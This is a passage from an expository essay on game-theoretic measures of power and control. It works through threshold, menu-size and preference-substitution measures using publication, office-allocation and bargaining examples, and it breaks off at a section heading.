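An agent with a low forcing threshold can get X without caring much about it. This may be because the agent's own part takes little effort. If submitting were half as much trouble, the author's threshold would drop by 0.1. It may also be because other people already favour X. If a friendly editor replaced an editor with *e* = −0.5, the author's threshold would fall from 0.7 to 0.2. Only the first reason seems to concern the author's own abilities. Brian Barry would presumably count much of the second as luck.

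A lower threshold doesn't always give an agent more control. An editor facing an author with *a* = 1 has a threshold of −0.8, so with *e* = −0.6 she publishes an article that she would have rejected as first written. She loses nothing by publishing it, because the author revises it just enough to make up for her dislike. A threshold of 0 is best for control in both directions, because the slightest preference for or against X is then enough. Complete control means having a threshold of 0 whatever the other agents want.

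A very high threshold can make control merely theoretical. An author who has to pay for a translation, so that submitting costs him 5, would still get published if *a* were high enough, but perhaps no author has ever cared that much about an article.

The economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games* that a measure of A's power over B must include two opportunity costs as well as the changes A can cause in B's behaviour. The first, the costs of A's power, is what A gives up to acquire or use it. The second, the strength of A's power, is what B would lose by not complying. Dahl credited Harsanyi with introducing costs. Shapley and Shubik had already published their index of voting power in 1954, so Rausser and Swinnen are too generous in crediting Harsanyi's 1962 work with bringing game theory to a subject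 that only sociologists had studied.

Both of Harsanyi's quantities, the cost and the strength of power, have counterparts in the revision game. With a friendly editor at *e* = 0.5, the author gives up 0.2 to get published, and the editor would lose 0.5 by rejecting the article. With a hostile editor at *e* = −0.5, he still gets published, but he gives up 0.7 and she would lose nothing by rejecting the revised article, so his power has a higher cost and zero strength.

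Strength is useful for describing failed attempts at influence. Baldwin cites economic sanctions against Rhodesia, which might not change the government's conduct but did make its policies more costly. He also quotes a case from Harsanyi in which one country unconditionally supplies arms to another and thereby induces it to attack a third. In terms of thresholds, the supplier has reduced how much the second country must want the attack for it to be worthwhile.

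Riker left Harsanyi's costs out of his comparison of theories of power because he thought they did not affect the basic theory, and he was partly right. Raising the author's cost of submitting never removes his control if every weight is admissible, because an author who cared enough would still submit. But other people's costs can remove it: if blocking cost the rival 0.05 instead of 0.4, she would block the minor journal too, and the author would have no control at any weight.

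Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, pointed out pitfalls in Harsanyi's treatment of costs and stressed how much weaker parties influence stronger ones. He also wanted Harsanyi's concept to cover influence through anticipated reactions. The cost of using such influence is hard to specify. For example, the editor with *e* = −0.5 gets a revision worth 0.5 to her simply because the author knows she is hard to please.

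Caring a lot about something can also give other people power over you. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and equated it with B's dependence on A. B depends on A more the more B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and less the more easily B can reach those goals without A. Someone building a house depends on a lender more if he badly wants the house, and less if other lenders would also finance it.

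Suppose, for example, that the editor in the revision game announces in advance how much revision she requires and sticks to it. She can demand 0.8 from an author with *a* = 1, and he will comply. Publication still occurs at exactly the same values of *a* and *e*, so the author's threshold hasn't changed, and he has as much control over publication as before. But the further his enthusiasm exceeds the threshold, the more extra revision he must now do.

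But the editor's threat to hold out for 0.8 has to be believable. If *e* = −0.5 and a revision of 0.6 arrived, she would be better off accepting it. Bosworth argues that reputations make threats believable, and that these reputations have their own thresholds, which he calls tipping points.

### Comparing weights

Suppose the author has *a* = 0.7 and the editor has *e* = −0.5. Cardinal utility has no natural unit, so we can't conclude from these numbers that the author cares more about publication than the editor cares about preventing it. If an analyst multiplied all of the author's utilities by ten, his threshold would be 7 instead of 0.7 and his submission cost would be 2 instead of 0.2, but he would make exactly the same choices. The ratio of threshold to submission cost would not change. Facing this editor, the author must value publication at three and a half times the submission cost.

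The assumption that a revision lowers the author's payoff by *r* and raises the editor's by *r* just sets the unit for the editor's payoff, which is how much she gains from a revision that lowers his payoff by 1. Despite appearances, it doesn't compare one person's payoff with the other's.

De Luca calculates how much weight a player must give to the other's payoff for cooperation to be worthwhile in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −6. Let a player give weight *c* to the other's payoff and 1 − *c* to their own. If the other player defects, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5. Cooperating is then worthwhile if 5*c* > 1 − *c*, or *c* > 1/6.

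Multiplying the other player's payoffs by ten lowers the threshold to 1/51, although neither player's own tastes have changed. De Luca accepts that his method requires a way to compare utilities between players.

One practical remedy is to express weights in something both agents can give up, such as time or money. If submitting takes the author four hours, and every hour is equally burdensome, then 0.2 corresponds to four hours and his threshold of 0.7 to fourteen. An analyst could ask how many hours the editor would spend to keep the article out and compare the answer with the author's fourteen.

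Such a comparison shows what each agent would sacrifice, which may differ from how much each one cares. Giving up an hour is harder for the parent of a newborn than for someone with nothing to do. Similarly, a rich editor may offer more money to stop an article than a poor author could offer to publish it, even if publication matters far more to the author. Concluding who cares more requires an assumption about what an hour or a dollar is worth to each agent.

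Baldwin points out that political power has no standard measure like money, which can measure purchasing power because the same currency buys cars, meals and haircuts. Without one, he expects estimates of anyone's overall power to remain controversial. Comparing two agents' thresholds for a single outcome is a smaller task, since it requires only one thing that both would be willing to give up.

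## The set of outcomes an agent's preferences can produce

When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, one way to measure an agent's influence is to vary the agent's preferences and see how large the set of resulting outcomes is. Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, credit this idea to Ulysse Lojkine's unpublished paper *A general power index* (2022). Lojkine defines a player's power as the measure of the set of outcomes that can arise in equilibrium as that player's preferences vary. The measure can be the number of outcomes if the set is finite, or the set's length if it is an interval.

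With the others' preferences fixed at *q*, the set for agent *i* is

*S*ᵢ(*q*) = { *f*(*p*, *q*) : *p* is an admissible preference of agent *i* }.

In the publication game, an agent's set contains both outcomes if the agent controls publication, and only non-publication otherwise. With two outcomes, the measure therefore gives the same information as the yes-or-no definition.

In the example from Brihaye and colleagues, where Player 1 can end the game with *x* or let Player 2 pick *y* or *z*, Player 2's set is {*x*, *z*}. She never gets *y*, because Player 1 ends the game whenever he expects her to pick it. Her set has two members, but if she likes *y* best and *x* least, she gets *x*. The size of the set measures how much the outcome varies with her preferences, whether or not it varies in her favour.

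### Why strategy-proofness matters

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, avoid this problem by considering only strategy-proof mechanisms. In the mechanisms they study, all agents report their preferences, and the reports determine the outcome. Such a mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can do better by lying. An agent whose true preferences are *p* must like *f*(*p*, *q*) at least as much as *f*(*p*′, *q*), for every false report *p*′ and every combination *q* of the other agents' reports.

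Basteck and Lojkine define an agent's menu as the set of outcomes the agent can obtain by varying their report. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when every agent always gets the item they like best on their menu. In a strategy-proof mechanism, a larger menu is therefore good for the agent.

Suppose a clerk asks the players for their preferences and then announces the equilibrium outcome. The game's outcome function is strategy-proof if no player can ever gain by lying to the clerk. The original publication game meets this condition. If the editor is friendly, the author gains from publication exactly when *a* is above 0.2, and an honest report gets him published in exactly those cases. The editor has no reason to lie either.

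Several of the other examples fail because an agent can gain by misreporting preferences. Player 2 could get *z* instead of *x* by claiming to prefer *z* to *y*. The author whose rival blocks him at *w* = 1 could report *w* = 0.25 and appear in the minor journal. In the revision game, a friendly editor facing a keen author could claim to dislike the article and get a revision she didn't need.

Basteck and Lojkine also mention an argument by the economist Itai Sher that measures based on being pivotal overestimate voters' freedom when there are more than two options and voters can gain by misreporting. Suppose the options are *x*, *y* and *z*, four people have split their votes equally between *x* and *y*, and ties go to *x*. A fifth voter can produce *y* by voting for it, and any other vote produces *x*. If she likes *z* best and *x* least, an honest vote for *z* gives her *x*, and she can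 get *y* only by misreporting her favourite.

Strategy-proofness is a severe restriction that excludes much of what makes sequential games interesting, especially cases where other players respond to what an agent wants. Basteck and Lojkine hope that others will extend their approach to games in which the other players adjust their strategies. Lojkine's earlier definition already covers such games, but it does not guarantee that a larger set is worth having.

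### Freedom and power over others

People usually care about only part of an outcome. When a department allocates offices, for example, each person may care only about their own. Basteck and Lojkine treat two outcomes as the same for an agent if the agent would be indifferent between them under every admissible preference. An agent's freedom is the menu of outcomes they can produce by varying their own preferences, treating outcomes that are the same for them as one. Their power over another person or group is the menu they can produce in the same way, treating outcomes that are the same for that person or group as one.

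An agent can have power over others in this sense without wanting to dominate them. For example, someone who picks an office for its view may leave a colleague with a worse office without thinking about the colleague at all.

This framework includes two older subjects as special cases. The first is the ranking of opportunity sets, the collections of options open to a person, by the freedom they offer. An opportunity set is the menu of a mechanism with one agent, who reports a ranking and receives the highest-ranked option available. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 that three conditions are enough to justify ranking these sets by their number of options. All sets with a single option must offer equal freedom, adding an option must always increase freedom, and adding the same new option to two sets must not change which of them offers more.

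The other special case is a vote between Yes and No. A voter's menu is {Yes, No} if her vote is decisive and contains only one outcome if it isn't. Its average size is therefore 1 plus the probability that her vote is decisive. The standard voting indices correspond to that probability under particular assumptions about how the others vote.

Having a large menu is different from being satisfied, as the unanimous board showed, but Basteck and Lojkine find that the two are closely connected when whole mechanisms are compared. One mechanism gives an agent at least as much freedom as another if, whatever the other agents' preferences, the agent's menu under the first includes everything on their menu under the second. Suppose that for every outcome an agent might care about, some admissible preference ranks it first. Then one strategy-proof mechanism is at least as good as another for everyone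 in every case, and sometimes better for someone, exactly when it gives everyone at least as much freedom and someone strictly more.

Under a strategy-proof mechanism, agents get their favourite item on the menu, so adding items can't hurt them. Conversely, if the first mechanism's menu lacks an item that the second one offers, an agent who likes that item best would get it only under the second, so the first can't be at least as good in every case.

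For example, both parties have at least as much freedom in the publication game as with a journal that never publishes anything, and neither is ever worse off. Letting the author publish without the editor's consent would increase his freedom and remove hers, so neither that arrangement nor the publication game is better for both parties.

### Allocating three offices

Suppose three people must each get one of three offices: corner, garden and street. Person 2 ranks them corner, street, garden, and Person 3 ranks them corner, garden, street. How much influence does Person 1 have?

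Under a serial dictatorship, Person 1 picks first, then Person 2, and Person 3 gets the remaining office. Under the top trading cycles rule, each person starts out owning an office. Here Person 1 owns the corner office, Person 2 the garden office and Person 3 the street office. Everyone points to the owner of the office they like best. Whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, each person in it takes the office of the person they point to and leaves. Someone who points to themselves keeps their own office and leaves. The rest repeat the process with the offices that remain.

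| Person 1's favourite | Serial dictatorship: Person 2, Person 3 | Top trading cycles: Person 2, Person 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Street, garden | Street, garden |
| Garden | Corner, street | Corner, street |
| Street | Corner, garden | Garden, corner |

Person 1 gets their favourite office in every row under both rules, so their freedom is 3. Their power over the other two people together is also 3, since each row gives those two a different pair of offices. The rules differ in Person 1's power over one other person. Person 1's preferences can put Person 3 only in the garden or the street office under the serial dictatorship, but in any of the three offices under top trading cycles. Basteck and Lojkine use the top trading cycles part of this example in one of their proofs.

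A mechanism is non-bossy if no agent can change what others get without also changing their own outcome. It is non-autarkic if no agent can change their own outcome without also changing someone else's. When both conditions hold, each agent has exactly as many possible outcomes for themselves as possible combinations of outcomes for the others, so their freedom matches their power over everyone else together. Basteck and Lojkine therefore interpret bossiness as having more power over other people than over oneself.

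Their main results on allocation concern rules that are efficient and group-strategy-proof. An allocation is efficient if no reallocation would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. A rule is group-strategy-proof if no group can gain by misreporting their preferences together. Every such rule sometimes distributes freedom very unequally. If all *n* people rank the objects the same way, the person who gets the best object could have had any of them, the person who gets the second-best could have had all but one, and so on down to the last person, who had no choice.

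None of these rules gives people more freedom on average than the others. If every ranking is equally likely and people's rankings are independent, the average menu under each rule has (*n* + 1)/2 objects, or two when there are three offices.

With at least four people, top trading cycles rules are the only rules in this class under which every person has complete freedom when the others have certain preferences. They are also the only ones under which, for any two people, there is a situation where the first person's preferences determine which object, out of all the objects, the second person gets.

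At the other extreme are serial dictatorships and a slightly larger class called bipolar serial dictatorships, in which two people may share the initial ownership. These are the only efficient and group-strategy-proof rules under which nobody's preferences can move another person between more than two objects. Their drawback is that they fix the order of priority, at least after the first two people, before anyone states their preferences. With four or more people, no efficient and group-strategy-proof rule can both offer everyone the possibility of complete freedom and keep power over individuals this low.

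Even under the limit of two outcomes, an agent can have a lot of power over another. A colleague whose whim decides whether you get the best office or the worst arguably has more power over you than one who can move you among three similar offices. Counting outcomes ranks the second colleague as more powerful.

If ownership lasts until the owner receives an object, and every remaining object has an owner, then one person has power over another exactly when the first person's menu includes everything on the second's. So if Person 1 has power over Person 2, and Person 2 has power over Person 3, then Person 1 also has power over Person 3.

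This can fail if someone is a broker, who controls an object and can trade it but generally can't keep it. Suppose Person 1 is the broker for the corner office, Person 2 owns the garden office and Person 3 owns the street office. Person 1 likes the garden office best, Person 2 the street office and Person 3 the corner office, so all three get their favourites. If Person 1 wanted the street office instead, Person 2 would be left with the garden office. If Person 2 wanted the corner office, Person 3 would be left with the street office. But Person 3 gets the corner office whichever office Person 1 wants, because Person 1 has to trade it away.

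### What an agent can force

Effectivity functions describe power without reference to preferences, by specifying what each player or coalition can guarantee through its actions. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced them in 1982 to study voting in committees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) defines an effectivity function *E* as assigning to each coalition *C* a collection of sets of outcomes. A set *X* belongs to *E*(*C*) if *C* can guarantee that the outcome lies in *X*. If *C* can guarantee *X*, it can also guarantee any larger set that includes *X*.

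In the publication game, each party has a veto, so each can guarantee {not published}. Neither can guarantee {published} alone, because submitting or accepting guarantees only {published, not published}, the set of all outcomes. Together they can force either outcome.

These facts are the same in all four rows of the original table because they depend only on the game form, but the set of outcomes that each party's preferences can produce varies. When the editor is hostile, the author's set contains only non-publication. A friendly editor adds publication to the set, although the author's actions can guarantee no more than they could with a hostile editor.

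An agent's set includes every outcome that the agent can force alone and might prefer to all others. It can also include outcomes the agent can't force. The author can't force publication, for example, but it is in his set when the editor is friendly.

The Encyclopedia's main example is the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country could force a proposal through or stop one alone. France, Germany and Italy could force one through together, and any group with at least six votes could stop one.

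Luxembourg could never change what a coalition could force on a Commission proposal by joining it. Such a proposal needed 12 votes, and Luxembourg had one. The other countries all had even numbers of votes, so no group of them could have exactly 11. But proposals from elsewhere also needed the support of at least four states, so Luxembourg could decide the outcome when only the three largest countries were in favour.

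Logicians use effectivity functions to reason formally about statements such as "coalition *C* can ensure that the article is not published". This statement is true if the set of all outcomes in which the article is not published belongs to *E*(*C*). Because guarantees extend to larger sets, a coalition that can ensure one thing can also ensure whatever follows from it. For example, if it can ensure that the article appears in May, it can ensure that the article appears in spring. But a coalition that can ensure either of two things may not be able to ensure both together. In the revision game, the author could ensure a long revision or ensure no revision, but not both.

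Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, two theorists of voting power, argued that taking people's actual preferences into account risks changing the question from who can get what to who does get what. Basteck and Lojkine reply that their measure takes only the *other* agents' preferences as given, so it still measures what the agent could get by wanting something different, given real obstacles such as a hostile editor. An effectivity function is the better tool if nobody knows the players' preferences yet, or if a constitution must protect people whatever the others want.

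### Measuring an infinite set

Counting works well for offices but less well in the revision game, where the amount of revision can be treated as part of the outcome. An editor facing an author with *a* = 1 may end up with no publication, or with publication after any amount of revision between 0 and 0.8, depending on how much she dislikes the article. An author facing a particular editor has only two possible outcomes, no publication or publication with the revision that editor requires.

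If we count outcomes, the editor's preferences can produce infinitely many and the author's can produce two. If we instead measure the length of the set of outcomes, the editor's influence is 0.8 and the author's is 0, even though the author's preferences decide whether the article appears. The editor's ability to prevent publication also adds nothing to this measure, because a single extra outcome has no length.

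The choice of scale matters too. If *a* were 0.6 instead of 1, the editor's interval would shrink from 0.8 to 0.4, so her influence would halve. If we instead measured revisions by how much they help readers, and this benefit grew with the square root of the work, her influence would fall by only about 29%. Görlach and Motz object that Lojkine's approach requires a choice of measure and that there is no obvious choice when the range of outcomes is unlimited. For example, the sets of all prices above 1 and all prices above 2 both have infinite length, although the second is only part of the first.

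Even finite counts depend on how finely the outcomes are described. Pattanaik and Xu pointed out that if a person can already travel in a blue car, simple counting treats adding a red car as an increase in freedom. Basteck and Lojkine merge the two options if the person would be indifferent between them under every admissible preference. But if even one admissible preference includes a slight liking for red, the cars count as two options again.

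### Far-fetched preferences

The size of the set, like control itself, depends on which preferences the analyst admits. Admitting a bizarre preference can only enlarge the set or leave it unchanged. Suppose the analyst allows for an editor who would accept a submission only if it were written in verse. If some author is willing to comply, the editor's set then includes "published in verse", even if no real editor has ever had that preference.

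Görlach and Motz note that calculating equilibria for every possible preference is usually infeasible, so the analyst has to choose which preferences to consider. They also propose, as an axiom for measures of bargaining power, that considering additional hypothetical preferences should not change a player's score. The size of the outcome set violates this axiom whenever one of the added preferences leads to a new outcome.

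Excluding odd preferences also creates a problem. Basteck and Lojkine's theorem about freedom and welfare requires every relevant outcome to be somebody's possible favourite. In their example, with the outcomes relabelled here, an agent might like *x* or *y* best but always likes *z* least. One mechanism gives the agent whichever of *x* and *y* they prefer, and another always imposes *z*. The first is better for the agent, but it doesn't offer more freedom in the sense of including every outcome the other offers, because it leaves out *z*. To restore the theorem, one would have to admit an agent who likes *z* best. Counting outcomes ranks the first mechanism higher without admitting such an agent, because it offers two outcomes and the second offers only one.

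### Likelihood and cost

A set shows which outcomes are possible but not how many of the agent's possible preferences lead to each. The author with a friendly editor gets published whenever *a* is above 0.2, while the author with a rival gets published only if *w* is above 0.2 and at most 0.3. Yet both authors have a set of size two if we consider only whether the article appears.

The size of the menu has a probabilistic meaning if every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, an agent with *s* of *m* possible outcomes on the menu has a probability of *s*/*m* of getting their favourite. With two out of five on the menu, the probability is 40%, and there is a 30% chance that neither of the agent's top two choices is available (3/5 × 2/4). These figures are of little use for a real author, who is far more likely to want publication than to want to avoid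 it.

The set also doesn't show how much the agent must do or give up to get an outcome. In the revision game, the author's set includes publication no matter how hostile the editor is, but a more hostile editor requires more revision.

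## Measuring the effect of a change in preferences

Another way to measure an agent's influence is to make a specific change to the agent's preferences and see how far the outcome moves. Napel and Widgrén use the smallest possible change, while Görlach and Motz use a large one, giving one player the preferences of another. Both measure power ex post, at one actual preference profile, though an analyst can average either measure over many.

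### Small shifts

Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, wanted to replace an earlier index that mixed up power and success by scoring players on how close the outcome came, on average, to what they wanted. Napel and Widgrén imagine a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, subject to a majority vote. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. Because his tastes resemble his brother's, the index assigns him more power than the boys who vote.

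Their own measure suits outcomes that lie on a scale, such as the size of a budget. Each player *i* has an ideal point λᵢ, the outcome the player likes best, and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it. Let *x*(λ₁, …, λₙ) be the equilibrium outcome. Player *i*'s power is the derivative

*D*ᵢ = ∂*x* / ∂λᵢ,

which is the rate at which the outcome moves as the player's ideal point moves and everyone else's stays put.

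Suppose three people choose a number between 0 and 1 by majority vote, and their ideal points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The equilibrium outcome is the middle ideal point, 0.5. If the middle voter's ideal point shifts slightly, the outcome shifts by the same amount, so that voter has a power of 1. The other two have a power of 0, because a small change in their ideal points does not change the outcome.

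Power can also exceed 1. In another of their examples, an agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters and needs four votes. If the proposal fails, the outcome is 0. Each voter accepts any proposal up to twice their own ideal point, because anything higher is further from that point than 0 is. The highest proposal that can pass is therefore twice the second-lowest ideal point. If that ideal point is 0.3 and the setter would like 0.8, the setter proposes 0.6. Raising that voter's ideal point by 0.01 raises the proposal by 0.02, so the voter has a power of 2 and the setter has none. If the second-lowest ideal point is 0.5, the setter gets 0.8 and has a power of 1, and the voters have none.

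Napel and Widgrén also consider changing a player's action while keeping the preferences fixed, which can give a different result from changing the preferences. Suppose a hostile editor faces an author who is keen to publish. Switching the editor's strategy from "reject" to "accept" doesn't change the outcome if the author still doesn't submit his article. Switching her preferences does change it, because the author anticipates her new response and submits.

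The derivative doesn't work well when the outcome is yes or no. If publication counts as 1 and non-publication as 0, and the editor is friendly, the outcome jumps at the threshold *a* = 0.2, so the derivative doesn't exist there. At every other value of *a*, a small change has no effect, so the author's power is 0 whether the editor is friendly or hostile.

For discrete outcomes, Napel and Widgrén replace the derivative with the effect of a whole step. If a player's ideal point is either 0 or 1, the only possible step is from opposing publication to favouring it, or the reverse. The player has a power of 1 if this step changes the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, so the measure agrees with the yes-or-no definition of control. But with finely graded weights, the analyst must choose the size of the step. Lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.4 has no effect, but lowering it to 0.1 prevents publication.

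When outcomes vary in several ways, the analyst must also choose the direction in which to change the agent's preferences. For example, an editor might come to prefer shorter articles or more controversial ones, and the outcome could respond to only one of these changes.

Testing small shifts in a player's preferences can fail to detect that player's influence, even when outcomes lie on a simple scale. In an example from Görlach and Motz, two players must agree on a number. Player 1's ideal point is 1 and Player 2's is 2. Player 1 makes a single offer, and if Player 2 rejects it, the outcome is the status quo, 2.5. Player 2 accepts any offer from 1.5 to 2.5, so Player 1 offers 1.5.

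If Player 1's ideal point moved from 1 to 1.01, the offer would still be 1.5. The small-shift measure therefore gives Player 1 a power of 0. But if Player 1 wanted 2, the outcome would be 2. Player 1's preferences do affect the outcome, though only once the ideal point rises above 1.5. (Player 2 has a small-shift power of 2, because raising Player 2's ideal point by 0.01 raises the lowest acceptable offer by 0.02.)

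### Borrowing another player's preferences

Görlach and Motz begin with an example where the outcome alone doesn't show who had influence. Three allies have to agree on a reply to an attack from abroad. A wants to hit back hard, B wants to avoid a fight, and C prefers something in between. They settle on C's policy. Either C dominated the alliance, or A and B compromised. To find out which, we can ask what the alliance would have done if C had agreed with A or with B.

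Let *V*ᵢ be the utility that player *i* gets from the equilibrium outcome at some preference profile, always judged by *i*'s actual preferences. If *i* had *j*'s preferences, *i* would behave differently, but *V*ᵢ would still evaluate the result by what *i* really wants. Görlach and Motz define *i*'s power as

ρᵢ = (1/*k*) Σⱼ [*V*ᵢ(actual profile) − *V*ᵢ(*i* has *j*'s preferences)] / [*V*ᵢ(everyone has *i*'s preferences) − *V*ᵢ(everyone has *j*'s preferences)].

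The numerator of each fraction is what player *i* would lose if *i* behaved as though *i* had *j*'s preferences. The denominator is what a local dictator would lose from the same change. A local dictator affects the outcome as much as all the players together, so changing a local dictator's preferences has the same effect as changing everyone's. The sum runs over the *k* different preferences that other players have, except any that would make the denominator zero.

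In the bargaining example, Player 1 loses 0.5 when the outcome is 1.5 instead of 1. If Player 1 had Player 2's preferences, the outcome would be 2 and the loss, measured by Player 1's actual preferences, would be 1, which is 0.5 more. If both players had Player 1's preferences, the outcome would be 1, and if both had Player 2's, it would be 2, so a local dictator would lose 1. Player 1's power is therefore 0.5/1 = 0.5. The same calculation gives Player 2 a power of 0.5.

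The numerator and denominator use the same player's utility, so multiplying all of that player's utilities by ten leaves the score unchanged. The measure doesn't require comparing how much different players care about the outcome.

A second example has three players with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1. Player 1 makes an offer to Player 2. If Player 2 rejects it, Players 2 and 3 take turns making offers to each other until they agree. All three players are very patient, so Players 2 and 3 would settle at about 0.75, halfway between their ideal points. Player 2 likes 0.25 just as much as 0.75 and will accept it, so Player 1 offers 0.25.

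| Player | Given the preferences of | New outcome | Player's loss | Local dictator's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Player 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Player 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Player 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Player 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Averaging the ratios gives Players 1 and 2 a power of 0.5 each and Player 3 a power of −0.25. Player 3's extreme position makes rejecting the first offer less attractive to Player 2, who therefore settles for 0.25. If Player 3 were as moderate as Player 2, the outcome would be 0.5, which is better for the actual Player 3. Like the author whose rival blocks him because he is too ambitious, Player 3 has preferences that affect the outcome to his own disadvantage.

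### Five axioms

The idea of substituting preferences would fit many formulas. Görlach and Motz choose among them by listing properties that a measure of bargaining power should have:

1. **Invariance under irrelevant extensions.** If the analyst admits more hypothetical preferences but leaves the players and everything else alone, the scores stay the same.
2. **Null players.** A player whose preferences never affect the outcome, whatever anyone wants, has a power of 0.
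3. **Local dictators.** A local dictator has a power of 1.
4. **Compound games.** Suppose a lottery decides which of several games the players will play, and they all see the result before they start. A player's power in the whole is then the average of the player's power in each game, weighted by its probability. This applies only if the games have the same agreement payoffs, meaning the payoffs that would result if all players shared one set of preferences.
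5. **Proportionality.** If a small change in a player's preferences has the same effect in one game as a large change has in another, the player has proportionally more power in the first game.

For the fifth axiom, Görlach and Motz measure the size of a change in preferences by the loss it would cause a local dictator. Suppose a local dictator would lose 2 by adopting *j*'s preferences and 1 by adopting *k*'s. In one game, only the switch to *j*'s preferences affects the outcome, and the player loses 0.5 as a result. In another, only the switch to *k*'s does, and the player also loses 0.5. The axiom requires the player's power to be twice as high in the second game.

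They also require a conflict of interest, meaning that every player prefers the result of everyone sharing that player's preferences to the result of everyone sharing some other player's. This rules out games in which nobody can affect anything. To get a unique formula, they assume that if two players have different preferences, neither is indifferent between everyone sharing the first player's preferences and everyone sharing the second's. Under these conditions, they prove (Theorem 1) that the formula for ρ is the only one that satisfies all five axioms.

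In the proof, the first axiom implies that a player's score can depend only on profiles made up of preferences that some player in the game actually has. There are finitely many such profiles because there are finitely many players. The axiom of compound games then implies that, among games with the same agreement payoffs, the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the player's payoffs at those profiles.

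A null player's payoff can be high or low, but it does not depend on that player's preferences. To guarantee that a null player scores 0, the formula must have no constant term and use only differences between payoffs at profiles that are identical except for the player's own preferences.

The local dictator axiom restricts the formula further. Whether a player is a local dictator doesn't depend on what would happen if the other players' preferences also changed, so payoffs at those preference profiles can't affect the score. The formula therefore varies only the player's own preferences and holds everyone else's fixed at their actual values. The axiom also sets the scale, because the formula has to equal 1 for a local dictator.

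If the game contains only two different sets of preferences, the formula is complete. With more than two, the analyst must also choose a weight for each substitution. Proportionality requires weights inversely proportional to the local dictator's losses, so the result is a simple average of the ratios.

The axioms of null players and local dictators mainly set the lowest and highest values of the measure. Proportionality is less obvious, since someone could reasonably give more weight to larger changes in preferences, or consider only the largest. The first axiom has the most surprising consequences, which come up again below.

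### Power and a share of the cake

When players divide something they all want, economists usually measure each player's bargaining power by the share that player expects. Görlach and Motz prove that their measure equals this expected share if the players always divide the whole amount efficiently, including when they all want one person to have it.

The two measures differ when two players divide a cake as follows. A random draw gives Player 1 the whole cake with a probability of 90%. Otherwise, Player 2 proposes a division, and if Player 1 rejects it, neither gets anything. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, Player 2 proposes to keep the whole cake and Player 1 accepts. Player 1's expected share is therefore 90%. But the result would be the same even if Player 1 wanted Player 2 to have the cake, so Player 1's power is 0.

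Player 2 expects 10% of the cake and has a power of 1. If Player 2 wanted Player 1 to have the cake, Player 1 would always get it, and Player 2 would lose the expected 10%. Both players acting together could not change more than that, because neither can influence the random draw. A score of 1 therefore means that a player can change the outcome as much as all the players together could, though that change may be small.

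Suppose instead that the draw gives Player 1 a 90% chance to *propose* the division, and Player 2 proposes it otherwise. Each proposer keeps the whole cake, so Player 1 still expects 90% of it. But Player 1 could now give the cake away when proposing, and so has a power of 0.9. The usual measure is the same in both cases, although in Barry's terms Player 1 is mostly lucky in the first.

Görlach and Motz suggest using their measure to divide compensation among the members of a cartel. They assume that a firm's profit is all it gets from the agreement, and that a firm with another firm's preferences would stop producing. A firm's power is then its actual profit divided by the profit it would make as a monopolist. In their example, three firms have costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per unit and would make about 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12 as monopolists. If the cartel gave each of them a profit of 0.04, the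 firm with the highest costs would have the most power, about 0.33, and the firm with the lowest costs would have the least, about 0.20. Profits alone would suggest that the three had equal influence.

The scores in a game don't have to add up to 1. On the board of three that unanimously wants to publish an article, no single member can change the result, so a measure based on individual changes gives them all low scores. *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) found a similar pattern with an earlier version of its measure, using a model of European Union legislation estimated from decisions made between 2009 and 2019. The European Parliament had more power than either the European Commission or the Council of Ministers. However, the Commission and the Council often had similar interests, so each one's veto was redundant while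 the other had one. Together, they had far more influence than the Parliament.

### The publication game without a submission cost

Setting the submission cost *c* to 0 makes the measure easier to apply to the publication game, because both parties then care only about whether the article appears. In that case, the article is published if both *a* and *e* are above 0.

Suppose the author wants the article published and the editor doesn't. The article doesn't appear. If the editor had the author's preferences, it would appear, and she would lose −*e*, which is positive because *e* is negative. A local dictator would lose the same amount, because the article would appear if both had the author's preferences but not if both had the editor's. The editor's power is therefore −*e*/−*e* = 1. If the author had the editor's preferences, the article still wouldn't appear, so he would lose nothing and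 his power is 0.

If the editor wants publication and the author doesn't, the author scores 1 and the editor scores 0. Whoever opposes publication has all the power, no matter how weakly they oppose it or how strongly the other party wants it. The values of *a* and *e* cancel out, so the measure gives no information about thresholds.

The measure is undefined when the author and the editor agree. If both want publication, the article appears whether everyone has the author's preferences or everyone has the editor's, so the denominator is 0. It is also 0 if both oppose publication. This is a serious gap in a measure of control, because both parties have control in the first case and neither has it in the second.

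Görlach and Motz propose a convention for unanimous votes that gives a voter a power of 1 if the voter is pivotal and 0 otherwise. Under this convention, both parties score 1 when they both want publication and 0 when neither does. The scores then match the yes-or-no definition of control in every case, but in these two cases they come from the convention because the formula can't produce them.

Restoring the submission cost of 0.2 makes the author's preferences depend on that cost as well as on publication. An author with *a* = 0.1 would rather keep his article than submit it, so he counts as an opponent of publication even though he would like to be published.

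### Whose preferences to borrow

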